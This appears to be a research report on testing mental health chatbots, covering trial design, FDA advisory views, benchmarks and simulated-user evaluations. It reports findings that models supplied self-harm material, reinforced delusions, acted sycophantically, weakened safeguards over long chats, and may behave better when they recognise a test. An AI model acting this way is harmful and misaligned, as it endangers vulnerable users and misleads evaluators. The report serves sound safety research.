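A sham can separate the two, but Bos, Preller and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges With the Use of Digital Sham*, call designing a suitable one the biggest challenge in trials of digital treatments. It is especially hard for a chatbot, because a sham should leave out only the active ingredient, and nobody knows exactly what that is in a supportive conversation. If feeling heard is part of how therapy works, a warm and attentive sham will provide some of the treatment. People will stop using a cold one because it is too unpleasant.

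Researchers have tried or proposed several compromises. *GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression* (2025) describes a pilot that assigned Afghan women to an hour with GPT-4, an hour with a "supportive listener" chatbot or a waiting list. Comparing the two chatbots shows what GPT-4 adds to being listened to, though a single hour is too short to test a treatment. *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy*, a commentary on the ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues, suggests using conversations about impersonal topics as the placebo. John Torous, who sat on the FDA's committee, similarly proposed comparing a therapy chatbot with one that talks about the weather, a mindfulness app and no treatment.

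Even a sham app with very little content can do well in a trial. *Appropriate controls for digital therapeutic clinical trials*, a review, describes a trial of a schizophrenia app in which the comparison app displayed little more than a timer counting down to the end of the study. The comparison group improved on some secondary outcomes and did not do significantly worse than the treatment group. Ordinary online material can also be a strong comparator. *Digital Mental Health Research Priorities, Revisited* cites work in which collections of popular self-help content raised almost the same expectations as purpose-built programs and led to almost the same outcomes. The effect size between them was below 0.15, which would be less than one point on the PHQ-9.

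Using a general-purpose chatbot as the comparator creates practical problems. The chatbot may change during the trial, and people who talk to it in distress need the same protection as other participants. People in the other groups can also use one. Someone on a waiting list can open ChatGPT, for example, which would shrink the apparent benefit of the product on trial. Researchers should therefore ask all participants which other chatbots they use.

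Two real products usually differ in many ways. *Generative Experiences for Digital Mental Health Interventions* (2026) compared a system called GUIDE with an existing tool for reframing negative thoughts. GUIDE offered more kinds of exercise, used more than text, and could assemble its own sequence of activities, so the study tested the combination and could not show which feature mattered. A regulator deciding whether to allow a release can accept this limit, because people will use the whole product, but a maker who wants to credit a particular therapy needs to compare products that are more alike.

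Many trials so far have matched their groups poorly. Druart and colleagues give the example of comparing a highly engaging chatbot with a small amount of educational material. However, *Assessing the Quality of Evidence Regarding Permanently Listed Digital Health Applications (DiGAs)*, a review of the apps that German insurers cover, argues that comparing a product with standard care rather than a sham may better reflect how well it works in practice. A trial with three groups, such as the chatbot, a matched program and usual care, could make both comparisons but would need 50% more people than a trial with two.

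### Blinding

People on a waiting list know they don't have the chatbot. A trial can blind participants only when the comparator is also a program, and even then someone who uses ChatGPT every day may soon recognise a scripted imitation.

A sham app can work as a control for simpler products, because an app with fixed content is easier to imitate than a chatbot that answers anything. In *Development of a Sham Smartphone App for Opioid Use Disorder*, all but one of the participants believed that the sham was a real treatment, and their depression did not change significantly while they used it.

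When a convincing imitation is impossible, researchers can still hide which program they expect to do better. They might tell participants that the study compares two approaches to low mood, without calling either one the treatment. *Appropriate controls for digital therapeutic clinical trials* calls this being blind to the hypothesis rather than to the assignment. None of the trials in that review reported checking whether the blinding had worked. Researchers can check by asking participants after their first session which program they think they have and how much they expect it to help. Asking only at the end is less informative, because people who have recovered tend to guess that they had the real treatment.

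Researchers can also blind the people who assess symptoms, even in a trial with a waiting list, as *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being* did. This blinding helps little if the main outcome is a questionnaire, because participants then assess themselves. An interview with a clinician who doesn't know the person's group is better, though the clinician still depends on what the person says. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Executive Summary* (2025) recommends giving staff comparable training for both programs and having someone independent evaluate the blinding before the main trial begins.

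### Endpoints

The PHQ-9 is cheap and familiar, and its scores are easy to compare between trials. By a common rule of thumb, a five-point change in one person's score is large enough to matter, but that threshold does not apply directly to the average difference between two groups. If four in ten users improved by an extra five points with a chatbot and the rest saw no extra improvement, the average advantage would be two points. It would also be two points if every user improved by an extra two, which few might notice. A trial should therefore report the share of each group that improved by at least five points, as well as the averages.

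Several of the FDA's advisers thought the PHQ-9 was not enough. Jessica Jackson, a psychologist, objected that it cannot distinguish symptoms that might point to a different diagnosis. Torous argued that treatment aims to let people do things that matter to them again, and that a good measure of daily functioning would be much better. Dorsey suggested using the phone to count steps. Hope cannot inflate a step count as easily as a questionnaire answer, but people also walk more for unrelated reasons, such as better weather or a new dog, so step counts would work better as supporting evidence than as the main endpoint.

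Jackson also wanted to know how often a chatbot misses an emergency. To measure this, researchers would have to read the conversations that the software didn't flag as well as those it did, and interview participants, since some people never tell the chatbot about a crisis. Suppose that 20 participants have a suicidal crisis and the chatbot recognises 16. It has missed 20% of the crises, but a team that read only the flagged conversations would find 16 crises and no misses. Omer Liran, a psychiatrist, asked for the same active search for side effects such as psychosis, isolation and lost friendships, which many studies don't look for.

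Time spent with the chatbot is worth recording but is a poor measure of success. In the Limbic trial, heavier use brought no extra improvement. People may stop using a chatbot because they have recovered, or use it all night because they are becoming dependent on it. Chevon Rariy, an endocrinologist on the committee, expected too little use to have no effect and too much to do harm. If so, researchers need usage data to find a suitable amount of use. Heavy and light users differ in other ways, so comparing them isn't enough, but researchers could randomly assign people to different time limits.

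A trial also has to last long enough. Torous complained that much of the existing research shows only that people who used a product for two days felt better on the third. Areán recommended a follow-up of around three months. Even then, a good result might mean only that the chatbot helps while people keep using it. To learn whether the benefit lasts after they stop, researchers would have to end access and measure people again later. This would also show who finds it hard to stop.

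The list of desirable endpoints soon becomes too long. Thomas Maddox, a cardiologist, said he worried that no product would get through if the committee kept adding outcomes, and suggested leaving some until after release. Testing more outcomes also raises the risk of a false positive. If a useless chatbot is tested on 20 independent outcomes, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, the chance that at least one will look like a success is 64%. The usual remedy is to name one main endpoint in advance and treat the rest as supporting evidence, while still reporting every harm.

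Jackson asked what an endpoint measures when a generative chatbot tells each person something different. Trials of human therapy have the same difficulty, and they measure the average effect of a service whose sessions all differ. Areán answered that trained experts should rate the conversations for fidelity, meaning how closely the chatbot keeps to the therapy it is supposed to deliver. She thought departures were not necessarily bad, since a chatbot might come upon something that works better. But without those ratings, nobody could tell whether a successful trial of "cognitive behavioural therapy" had tested that therapy.

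### How many people a trial of benefit needs

For an average score such as the PHQ-9, the approximate number of people in each group is:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² ÷ *d*²

Here *d* is the difference the trial should be able to detect, and SD is the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's results vary. The 1.96 and 0.84 mean the same as in the calculation for harms, so the trial again has 80% power. With a standard deviation of 6 points, the top of the formula is about 564.

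| Difference to detect on the PHQ-9 | Plausible comparison | People needed in each group | To recruit, if 20% drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 points | Waiting list | 46 | 58 |
| 2 points | Active comparator | 141 | 177 |
| 1 point | Close rival | 565 | 707 |

Halving the difference a trial is designed to detect quadruples the number of people it needs. A company can therefore run a convincing-looking trial against a waiting list for a small fraction of the cost of testing the same chatbot against a good rival. A trial the size of Therabot's, with about 105 people in each group, can reliably detect a gap of about 2.3 points. That was enough for its comparison with a waiting list, but a trial of that size would probably miss a real one-point advantage over ChatGPT.

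### Showing that a chatbot is nearly as good

A maker may not need to show that its chatbot works better than a therapist. If the chatbot is cheaper and available at night, patients might accept a slightly smaller benefit. The conclusion of a non-inferiority trial depends heavily on the margin the researchers choose, which is how much worse than a therapist the chatbot can be and still pass.

To set a non-inferiority margin, researchers start with how much the comparator is known to help. Suppose earlier trials show that a form of therapy beats a sham by three points on the PHQ-9, with a confidence interval from two to four. The cautious estimate of the benefit is two points, but if the margin were also two, a chatbot could pass while being no better than a sham. Researchers therefore choose a smaller margin, often half the cautious estimate. Here that is one point, which preserves at least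 half of the therapy's benefit. They must also ask whether patients would accept losing that much, and reduce the margin if not.

If the chatbot and the therapy are equally good, the formula above gives the number of people needed, with the margin in place of the difference. A one-point margin requires 565 people in each group, which gives a 95% confidence interval extending about 0.7 points either side of the result. If the chatbot group finished 0.2 points worse, the true difference could plausibly be as large as 0.9 points, which is within the margin, so the chatbot would pass. If the group finished 0.5 points worse, the interval would reach 1.2 points and the chatbot would fail, even though an ordinary test would find no significant difference between the groups.

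Careless research can help a product pass a non-inferiority trial. If people skip their therapy sessions or answer the questionnaires at random, the two groups will look alike. Matching the therapy also proves little if the therapy works poorly, as group therapy did for anxiety in the Kai trial. Adding a third group that receives a sham or no treatment lets researchers check that the therapy worked in their own trial.

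### Participants

Jackson argued for excluding as few patients as possible, because companies can otherwise win authorisation by testing on the easiest patients and then sell to everyone else. *When can AI psychotherapy be considered comparable to human psychotherapy?* offers makers a choice between showing that the chatbot works across a wider range of illness and presenting it only as a tool for something limited, such as mild depressive symptoms. The narrower claim is more honest, but it won't stop people outside that group from using the chatbot on their phones. A person with mild depression can also become suicidal during treatment, so even a maker with a narrow claim needs evidence about people at risk.

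The argument for excluding people in danger is that researchers should not expose them to an unproven product. Wayne Goodman, a psychiatrist on the committee, would have left out people with suicidal thoughts, though he was discussing a chatbot that diagnoses and treats people without a clinician. This argument is a good reason not to begin with people in danger, but a weaker reason to exclude them from every trial before release, because some of them will use the released product with less protection than a trial could give them.

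Several precautions would make their inclusion safer. A clinician could first assess each person and agree an emergency plan with them, and the chatbot could be added to their usual treatment instead of replacing it. During the trial, software could flag possible crises while trained staff read the messages. Therabot's team did this in near real time. The GUIDE study used automatic moderation and a daily manual review, which was probably adequate for a stress tool but could leave a suicidal person waiting until the next day. Jackson wanted a one-tap button connecting users to a human, paid for by the developer and not dependent on stretched public helplines. An independent safety board should also be able to stop the trial if one group is suffering more harm.

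Both groups need the same protection, or the trial will partly be comparing having a safety team with having none. But close supervision makes the result harder to apply to a product that people use alone, as Areán acknowledged. Researchers can limit this problem by recording each time staff stepped in and what the chatbot had done by then. If staff had to step in to help ten people whom the chatbot had failed, the chatbot was unsafe to use without supervision, even though the trial may have been safe.

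Areán warned that samples recruited through social media are becoming untrustworthy and said that early trials should verify who their participants are. People who invent symptoms to collect a payment can distort the results in either direction. If participants give a false name and location, a crisis team may also be unable to find them in an emergency.

### What the FDA's advisers wanted

On 6 November 2025, FDA staff asked the agency's Digital Health Advisory Committee to consider a hypothetical chatbot, built on a large language model, for people aged 22 and over who are not in therapy. A clinician prescribes it to an adult with major depression who is often tearful under stress and has repeatedly refused therapy, but is willing to try software. The patient uses it alone at home as a complete treatment.

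Members saw benefits in such a product, including quicker help, support at one in the morning and access for rural patients. Philip Rutherford, of the National Council for Mental Wellbeing, thought that something was better than nothing if it came with appropriate controls. Liran agreed only if the benefits outweighed the risks. Torous wanted to assume that bad advice will lead to a death and require proof otherwise for each chatbot. The calculations for rare harms show that no trial of ordinary size could provide that proof for deaths, so his standard would have to use more common events, such as missed crises.

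FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) lists the evidence that the committee supported before release:

- a stronger comparator than a waiting list
- as few exclusions as possible
- measures of functioning and patients' own reports, as well as the PHQ-9
- the rate at which the chatbot misses safety events
- testing under a clinician's supervision before testing without it.

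FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), the agency's first account of the meeting, says more gently that waiting lists "may not be ideal" as comparators. Both documents indicate what kind of trial a company should run, but neither sets a number of participants, a minimum benefit or a non-inferiority margin, so a company could not tell from them what result would be good enough.

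**Sale without a prescription.** The FDA then asked about selling the same chatbot over the counter to people who already had a diagnosis. Members would consider this only for mild depression. Goodman suggested a PHQ-9 score below 10, but doubted that a self-completed form could guarantee that a case was mild. Members also wanted proof of the diagnosis, and trials by independent investigators showing that the chatbot worked as well alone as with a human involved. Dorsey asked for years of safety data from thousands of people. Melissa Clarkson, the consumer representative, said that relatives might use the same phone, so the maker should also show that the chatbot does not harm people without depression.

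These demands are harder to meet together. People with mild symptoms have less room to improve, so the difference between groups will probably be small, and detecting it will take a large trial. A non-inferiority trial would need more than 1,100 people to show that the chatbot alone is less than one point worse than a supervised version.

**Self-diagnosis.** In the next scenario, the chatbot would also diagnose depression in people who had never seen a clinician about it. Testing this requires a separate kind of study, in which clinicians and the chatbot independently assess the same people and researchers count how often they agree. Joyce Ho, the computer scientist, thought good evidence of this kind would probably be enough for the diagnostic part. The psychiatrists were more doubtful. Depression can result from a thyroid disorder or substance use, which a conversation may not reveal, and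 Goodman said no biological marker can confirm the diagnosis. Rariy thought a voice-based marker might help, but still wanted the chatbot to rule out other illnesses and refuse to treat anyone it could not diagnose.

Members thought the riskiest of the three chatbots was the one that diagnosed and treated several disorders related to sadness. They asked for several layers of assessment and long-term research, and Jackson said that a single trial would not be enough. She suggested controlling access the way American pharmacies do with pseudoephedrine, a decongestant that they keep behind the counter and sell only to customers who show identification.

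Nicholas Jacobson, of the Therabot team, had argued earlier that day against regulating disorder by disorder. He said that most people with one mental health problem have another, and that the problems are often linked, as when social anxiety leads someone to drink. Therapists routinely adapt to this. This is a strong argument for enrolling people with several disorders in trials, but it does not show that a chatbot can tell those disorders apart, which was the committee's main worry.

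**Children and adolescents.** The FDA asked the committee whether its advice on the prescription chatbot would change for patients aged 21 and under. The committee wanted large, well-controlled trials led by specialists, with a product designed for each stage of development. Members also proposed limits on use, such as 20 minutes a day. Dorsey wanted longer follow-up than for adults, because two years of treatment could affect a 14-year-old's development in a way it would not affect a 40-year-old's. Maddox was uneasy about any adolescent using such a chatbot without a professional involved.

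Views on chatbots for children were not unanimous. Liran was comfortable with a clinician prescribing a chatbot to a child if there was some evidence that it did no harm and adults were supervising. Jackson noted that some states already pay for digital coping tools for young people, and that in some places students cannot get counselling without a parent's consent. Clarkson did not know whether parents should see what their child tells the chatbot, since a child who expects them to read it may say less. A paediatric trial could test this by randomly assigning families to different levels of parental access.

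## Can benchmarks and simulated users stand in for trials with people?

Benchmarks and simulated users can't yet stand in for trials with people. A bad score can be good evidence that a chatbot is unsafe to release, but a good score is weak evidence of how the chatbot will affect its users. When an Oxford-led team compared test scores with how well 1,298 people did with the same models, the scores predicted people's results poorly. The tests are still worth running because they are cheap, and developers can repeat them for every version and use them to explore dangers that no ethics board would allow in a trial.

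### Fixed prompts

Parks (2025), in *Is This Chatbot Safe and Evidence-Based?*, describes a benchmark as a set of inputs with rules for scoring the replies. A message from someone in despair has no single right answer, so testers score the reply against a rubric, a list of what a good reply should and shouldn't do. Clinicians can score the replies, but they are slow and expensive, so many testers give the rubric to a second language model, which acts as the judge.

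The simplest tests use single messages. Rosebud, which sells an AI journal, wrote five messages in which the user hints at suicide or disguises a dangerous request. In one, the user has just lost a job and asks about tall bridges in New York. Rosebud sends each message to a model ten times and scores the replies from 0 to 8 for recognising the crisis, preventing harm and offering help. Any reply containing information someone could use for self-harm fails automatically, even if it also gives a helpline number. According to Rosebud's *Introducing CARE*, models answered the bridge question without recognising the danger 86% of the time. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, averaged 2.4 on the whole test, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored a perfect 8.0.

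Newer models generally do better, but GPT-6 Astra scored 6.4, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6. Astra had nine critical failures in 50 replies and Sol had two. The test used only five messages, so all nine of Astra's failures could have been replies to the same message. Astra had done better than its predecessor in OpenAI's own tests for users under 18, so the choice of test can determine whether a new version looks safer.

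OpenAI's HealthBench is much larger and covers health in general. The 2025 survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that 262 physicians with experience across 60 countries helped develop HealthBench's 5,000 conversations and wrote the rubrics. Leading models had doubled their average score within a year, but their worst-case performance was about a third lower than that average. The worst case matters more for safety, because someone in an emergency may see only one reply.

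### Simulated users

People often mention suicide in passing, after many messages about something else. To test how a chatbot handles this, developers use simulated users, which are language models instructed to play someone in distress. One such test is VERA-MH, an open-source evaluation of how chatbots respond to suicide risk. Spring Health, which provides mental health care through employers and health plans, co-led its development.

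In *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026), a language model plays 100 people who vary in age, isolation, suicide risk and willingness to confide. Ten of them are not at risk, which helps to identify chatbots that raise false alarms. Each simulated person has two conversations with the chatbot, of up to 30 turns. A judge model then scores each conversation by answering up to 35 questions, most of them yes or no. The questions cover whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it directly, pointed the user to human help, was supportive and was honest about the limits of AI. In each of these five areas, the judge starts with the most serious failings and stops at the first one it finds, so developers can see exactly what went wrong. Testing one chatbot costs about $220.

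Spring Health also checked whether the judge agrees with clinicians. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six of the company's clinicians rated 90 conversations from an earlier version of the test, with three rating each one. The clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The main judge model's agreement with their majority view was 0.81.

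That is a respectable result, but the judge models missed 15 to 23% of the ratings that clinicians had marked as having a high potential for harm. The clinicians also disagreed with each other about a quarter of the time, most often because one rated the chatbot's behaviour as best practice while another rated it as potentially harmful. Even perfect agreement would show only that graders apply the rubric in the same way, not that a chatbot that follows the rubric prevents suicide attempts.

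The *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework*, a catalogue from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), reports that in published VERA-MH results, most models do well at noticing risk but much worse at asking about it and guiding people to human care. In the validation study, the judge marked half the conversations as potentially harmful because the chatbot never established whether the user was suicidal or in danger. Models also have room to improve on MindEval, a test from the company Sword Health that simulates therapy sessions, where CHAI reports average scores from 2.16 to 3.83 on a scale from 1 to 6.

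### Newer tests

Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, used information from real chats to make its simulated users more realistic. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their users' conversations and sent Transluce anonymised patterns. Transluce then simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users who had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. It tested 77 model versions, according to Jordan News' *A Concerning Gap in AI Chatbots*.

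Recent models were far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide or reinforce delusions. But most still too readily helped with farewell notes or fiction about suicide when the user's distress should have been apparent. Often the same reply both urged the user to seek support and supplied the harmful material. A test that only checked for a helpline number would pass such a reply.

A benchmark from mpathic, a company whose clinicians test AI systems, points to a similar weakness. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that fifty clinicians designed 300 role plays about suicide, and that the six models tested handled explicit risk better than subtle signs of it. The top model depended on the measure. GeekWire reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall score, while GPT-5.2 was best at avoiding harm but wasn't always proactive enough.

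In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replaced simulated users with real transcripts from 18 people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. They gave each model a conversation up to a certain message and recorded its reply. Every model tested showed less delusional and sycophantic behaviour than the original transcripts, but none was free of it, and newer or larger models were not consistently better.

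### The Oxford study

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues compared how the same models handled the same cases alone, with simulated users and with real people. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache. They agreed on the best course of action for each, using a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

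Between August and October 2024, the team recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked them to imagine they were the patient. It randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a comparison group that could use whatever they normally would at home, such as a web search. Each participant handled up to two scenarios, which produced 600 responses per group.

| Who handled the scenario | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best course of action |
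|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Model with a simulated user | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Model with a real person | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The chatbot could name a relevant condition almost every time on its own, but people who used it were worse at naming one than people who relied on a web search or their own knowledge. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high for people without the chatbot. The two groups chose the right course of action about equally often.

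The transcripts show why the models' knowledge often didn't reach users. People often left out important symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the team read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Partly as a result, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73% of conversations. People then had to pick it out from the other suggestions, about two-thirds of which were wrong, and they did this poorly. The models' advice was also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the models told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

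Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They first gave the models 236 multiple-choice questions about the same conditions, taken from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded.

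Simulated users did not predict people's results much better. The team replaced the participants with language models and ran each scenario ten times with each chatbot. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, the simulated users chose the right course of action either every time or never, whereas people's results varied much more. The simulated results were only weakly related to people's. With GPT-4o, people's accuracy was about 33 percentage points higher in scenarios that simulated users always got right than in those they always got wrong. With Command R+, the gap was 20 points and could have been due to chance. The team found no relationship for naming conditions. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios, but even the highest plausible values fall well short of the one-to-one match that would justify replacing people.

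The study is limited as evidence about mental health chatbots because its participants weren't ill or frightened, its scenarios were medical, and its models are now old. Newer models may be better at asking for missing information, which would fix part of the problem. Bean and colleagues expect these models to score higher on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether real users would benefit. A person who wants emotional support also doesn't have to choose between diagnoses. But people with suicidal thoughts often hide them, so even a chatbot that responds perfectly to a clear disclosure may never be given one by these users.

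### Do mental health scores predict what happens to people?

The direct evidence on mental health is thinner, and most of it concerns how closely the tests resemble real conversations. In the VERA-MH study, clinicians typically rated the simulated users' problems as mostly realistic and their writing style as only somewhat realistic. The most common complaint was that the simulated users repeated themselves. The researchers had told each simulated user how openly to talk about suicide, but the clinicians' impressions matched the instruction only 36.5% of the time. This is a serious flaw, since guarded users are the hardest for models to help. It is also unclear what clinicians should compare these conversations with because, as Belli and colleagues point out, therapists know what people say in therapy, and people write to chatbots more directly.

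DelusionEval offers a rare comparison between a test and conversations that people say harmed them. GPT-4o wrote most of the chatbot replies in the original transcripts. When Moore and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same conversations again, it showed much less of the harmful behaviour. They expected some improvement because they had chosen conversations that went badly, and a second attempt at the worst cases usually looks better. But they suspect that the test also left out things that contributed to the harm, such as the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations or the company's standing instructions, which would make chatbots look safer in the test than they are.

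Safety scores are also a poor guide to benefit, so a company needs evidence of both. GPT-4o had one of the lowest scores on Rosebud's test, but it was the main model behind ChatGPT during the ChatMind trial, in which ChatGPT seemed to ease depression. The two results are compatible because few people in a small trial are likely to send messages like those Rosebud wrote.

### What the tests miss

Most tests are short. The mpathic role plays last 10 to 15 turns, and VERA-MH starts every conversation with no memory of the last one. But ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations, and many of the reported harms followed months of use. Moore and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 showed more delusional behaviour when they gave it more of the preceding conversation. Even a few extra turns can matter. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2026) found in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose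 LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* that OLMo-2-32b became less likely to invite further conversation as users gave more signs of risk, which goes against good clinical practice.

Testers can make simulated conversations longer, but they still won't be able to observe some harms. A simulated user doesn't lose sleep, stop seeing friends or become distressed when the chatbot is unavailable.

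A model may also behave better if it recognises that it is being tested. VERA-MH's first simulated users would have been easy to spot because they wrote several grammatical paragraphs at a time, thanked the chatbot profusely and described their moods between asterisks. Belli and colleagues have since made them terser and more easily frustrated. Real messages, like those in DelusionEval, should be harder to tell from ordinary use.

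Companies can also train or adjust a chatbot to do well on a particular test. Spring Health's own AI, which helps members prepare for a first therapy session, initially scored 76 out of 100 on VERA-MH. Mathew writes in *How We Measured the Safety of our Mental Health AI* that the company used the results to improve what the system tells people while they wait for a clinician, and the score rose to 82. This may well have helped real users, and finding such faults is a good reason to run a test. But we can't tell from the score alone whether a chatbot has become safer or only better at VERA-MH. The test's rubric and 100 characters are public, and Belli and colleagues acknowledge that a company could tune its product to them or publish only its best results. A regulator could reduce this problem by having an independent body run the test with characters that the company has never seen.

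The scores can also understate how safe a product is. VERA-MH assesses only the chatbot's text, so it doesn't count other safeguards, such as a pop-up with crisis numbers or staff who step in.

### What they can do that trials can't

No ethics board would let researchers assign people with psychosis to a chatbot they suspect of reinforcing delusions, but researchers can test it with simulated users without putting anyone at risk. Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* describes the SIM-VAIL study, which tested nine chatbots in 810 conversations with simulated users who had depression, psychosis, obsessive-compulsive disorder, mania or insecure attachment. The chatbots behaved worst with the users who had psychosis or mania. Trials often exclude people with these conditions, so a simulation may be a company's only warning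 of such behavior before release.

Simulation can also look for uncommon failures cheaply. SIM-VAIL had 90 conversations per chatbot. By the rule of three, a chatbot with no failures in 90 conversations could still fail in up to 3.3% of similar ones. VERA-MH costs about a dollar per conversation, so 30,000 conversations would cost around $33,000 and, with no failures, could lower that limit to 1 in 10,000. A trial with 30,000 participants would cost far more. However, the limit would apply only to conversations like the simulated ones, and repeating the same 100 characters 300 times would add much less information than 30,000 different people. Developers can also rerun a simulation whenever they update the model, and Transluce's comparison of 77 versions would be impractical as a series of trials.

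Failures in these tests deserve more weight than successes. If a chatbot gives a simulated user advice on how to die, the company should fix the problem before people use it. If the chatbot passes, the company still has to find out how it behaves with people, whose messages are less predictable.

The first test with people need not be a clinical trial. Bean and colleagues recommend that developers test their systems with real users before release, and their study was fairly cheap. They paid each participant £2.25, about £2,900 in total, and finished collecting data in under eight weeks. Belli and colleagues decided against using human role-players for VERA-MH because of cost and ethical questions. Asking volunteers to act out a suicidal crisis could distress them, but they could safely play someone with work stress or poor sleep. That would be enough to show whether people understand the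 chatbot's advice and tell it what it needs to know.

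## What would a phased release look like, stage by stage?

In a phased release, a company would test its chatbot on simulated users first, then on a few dozen closely supervised volunteers, and then in a pilot study, a randomised trial and a limited release. It would open the chatbot to everyone only if the results at each stage were good enough. Regulators and researchers have published proposals for most of these steps, but they rarely specify how many people should take part or which result should stop a release.

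### The FDA's two axes of risk

The most detailed official ideas on phased release are in FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper of 18 August 2026. FDA stresses that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and sets no expectations about evidence. The agency asked the public 26 questions and took comments until 19 October. The ideas apply only to medical devices, which excludes wellbeing chatbots and general assistants.

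Testers check ordinary software by running a representative sample of inputs and seeing whether the outputs are right. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the FDA thinks generative AI may have too many possible inputs and outputs for this to be practical. The agency therefore suggests assessing the risk of each product function and asking for more evidence where the risk is higher.

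The FDA would judge risk on two axes. The first is how far the product directs or takes action. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), written by a consultancy that has lobbied for lighter testing before sale, lists four levels. A product may give information without steering the user, such as a risk score for heart disease; tell the user what to do, such as go to an emergency department; act under a clinician's supervision; or act alone. The second axis is how much harm relying on a wrong output could cause. Advice to put hydrocortisone on poison ivy ranks low on this axis and advice on adjusting insulin ranks high, although in both cases the product only gives information.

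A therapeutic chatbot could move across much of this grid in one conversation. It might explain what a panic attack is, suggest a breathing exercise, and then tell a user who mentions suicide that there is no need to call anyone tonight. The last reply is far more dangerous than the first two. The FDA is considering judging conversations by where they could realistically lead. Under that approach, a maker could not rely on a harmless opening.

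Careful wording would not lower the risk much either. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that a reply can become more directive as it becomes more specific or personal, even without words such as "should", and that adding "talk to your doctor" may not change this. Products for patients may also rank as riskier than products for clinicians, because patients are less able to spot a mistake. The FDA would count sending too many people to emergency care as a failure, as well as sending too few. A chatbot that told every sad user to call an ambulance would frighten people and teach them to ignore it.

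The FDA has already cleared one product that uses a language model in a narrow, supervised role. According to Innolitics, UpDoc, cleared in December 2025, talks with the user but follows a fixed protocol underneath. A therapeutic chatbot could hardly copy that design, because in therapy the conversation is much of the treatment.

### Testing a chatbot like a trainee doctor

The FDA models its approach to evidence on how doctors qualify. Doctors take exams, practise under supervision, and face further checks later, without being tested on every case they might meet. The FDA would similarly combine benchmarking, which tests the product without patients, with what it calls clinical confirmation. Both would apply to the finished product as people will use it, including its instructions and filters, not just the language model inside it.

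The FDA proposes ten elements for benchmarking and would choose among them based on the product's purpose and risk. The descriptions below summarize Innolitics' account.

| Group | Element | What testers would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | How soon it escalates, and whether it does so too rarely or too often |
| Safety | Staying within its role | Resistance to manipulation and to gradual drift, without refusing too much |
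| Safety | Knowing its limits | No false confidence, and deferring to clinicians when necessary |
| Clinical skill | Knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, special groups of patients |
| Clinical skill | Gathering information | Good follow-up questions, and no rush to a conclusion |
| Clinical skill | Numbers | Correct doses and units, and noticing implausible values |
| Clinical skill | Communication | Plain language, empathy, no coercion |
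| Generalisability | Consistency | Similar answers to reworded questions and in long conversations |
| Generalisability | Different groups | Performance across demographics, dialects and levels of literacy |
| Agents | Acting safely | Spotting tool errors, and human checks before irreversible steps |

The safety elements fit mental health chatbots well, and tests such as VERA-MH already cover some of them. But the list in Innolitics' account doesn't specifically cover emotional dependence or lost contact with other people, and benchmarks can't measure either.

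A company would fix its methods, scoring rules and pass marks before testing. Any grader, including a language model, would be independent of the company and of the model's developer. The FDA also warns that a model may have seen a public benchmark's questions in training, that most models may already score near the top, and that the questions may not resemble real use. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to let qualified outside bodies run the tests and look after the data.

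Because benchmarks may not predict how a product performs with patients, the FDA lists five methods of clinical confirmation, in order of rigour:

- retrospective evaluation, in which the company gives the product messages or records from past patients
- shadow deployment, in which the product runs alongside ordinary care but nobody sees or acts on its output
- standardised patients, who are trained actors playing a patient
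- clinician adjudication, in which clinicians judge how the product handled real cases
- a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial.

Retrospective evaluation and shadow deployment work better for software that reads scans than for a chatbot, because a scan stays the same whatever the software concludes, while a person's next message depends on the last reply. Suppose a therapy service runs a chatbot in shadow mode while a counsellor answers patients. A patient writes that they can't sleep. The chatbot would have asked about suicidal thoughts, but the counsellor asks about coffee, so nobody learns how the patient would have answered the chatbot's question. Actors playing patients can respond to the chatbot's own replies, but they don't have depression, so they can't show whether the chatbot reduces it.

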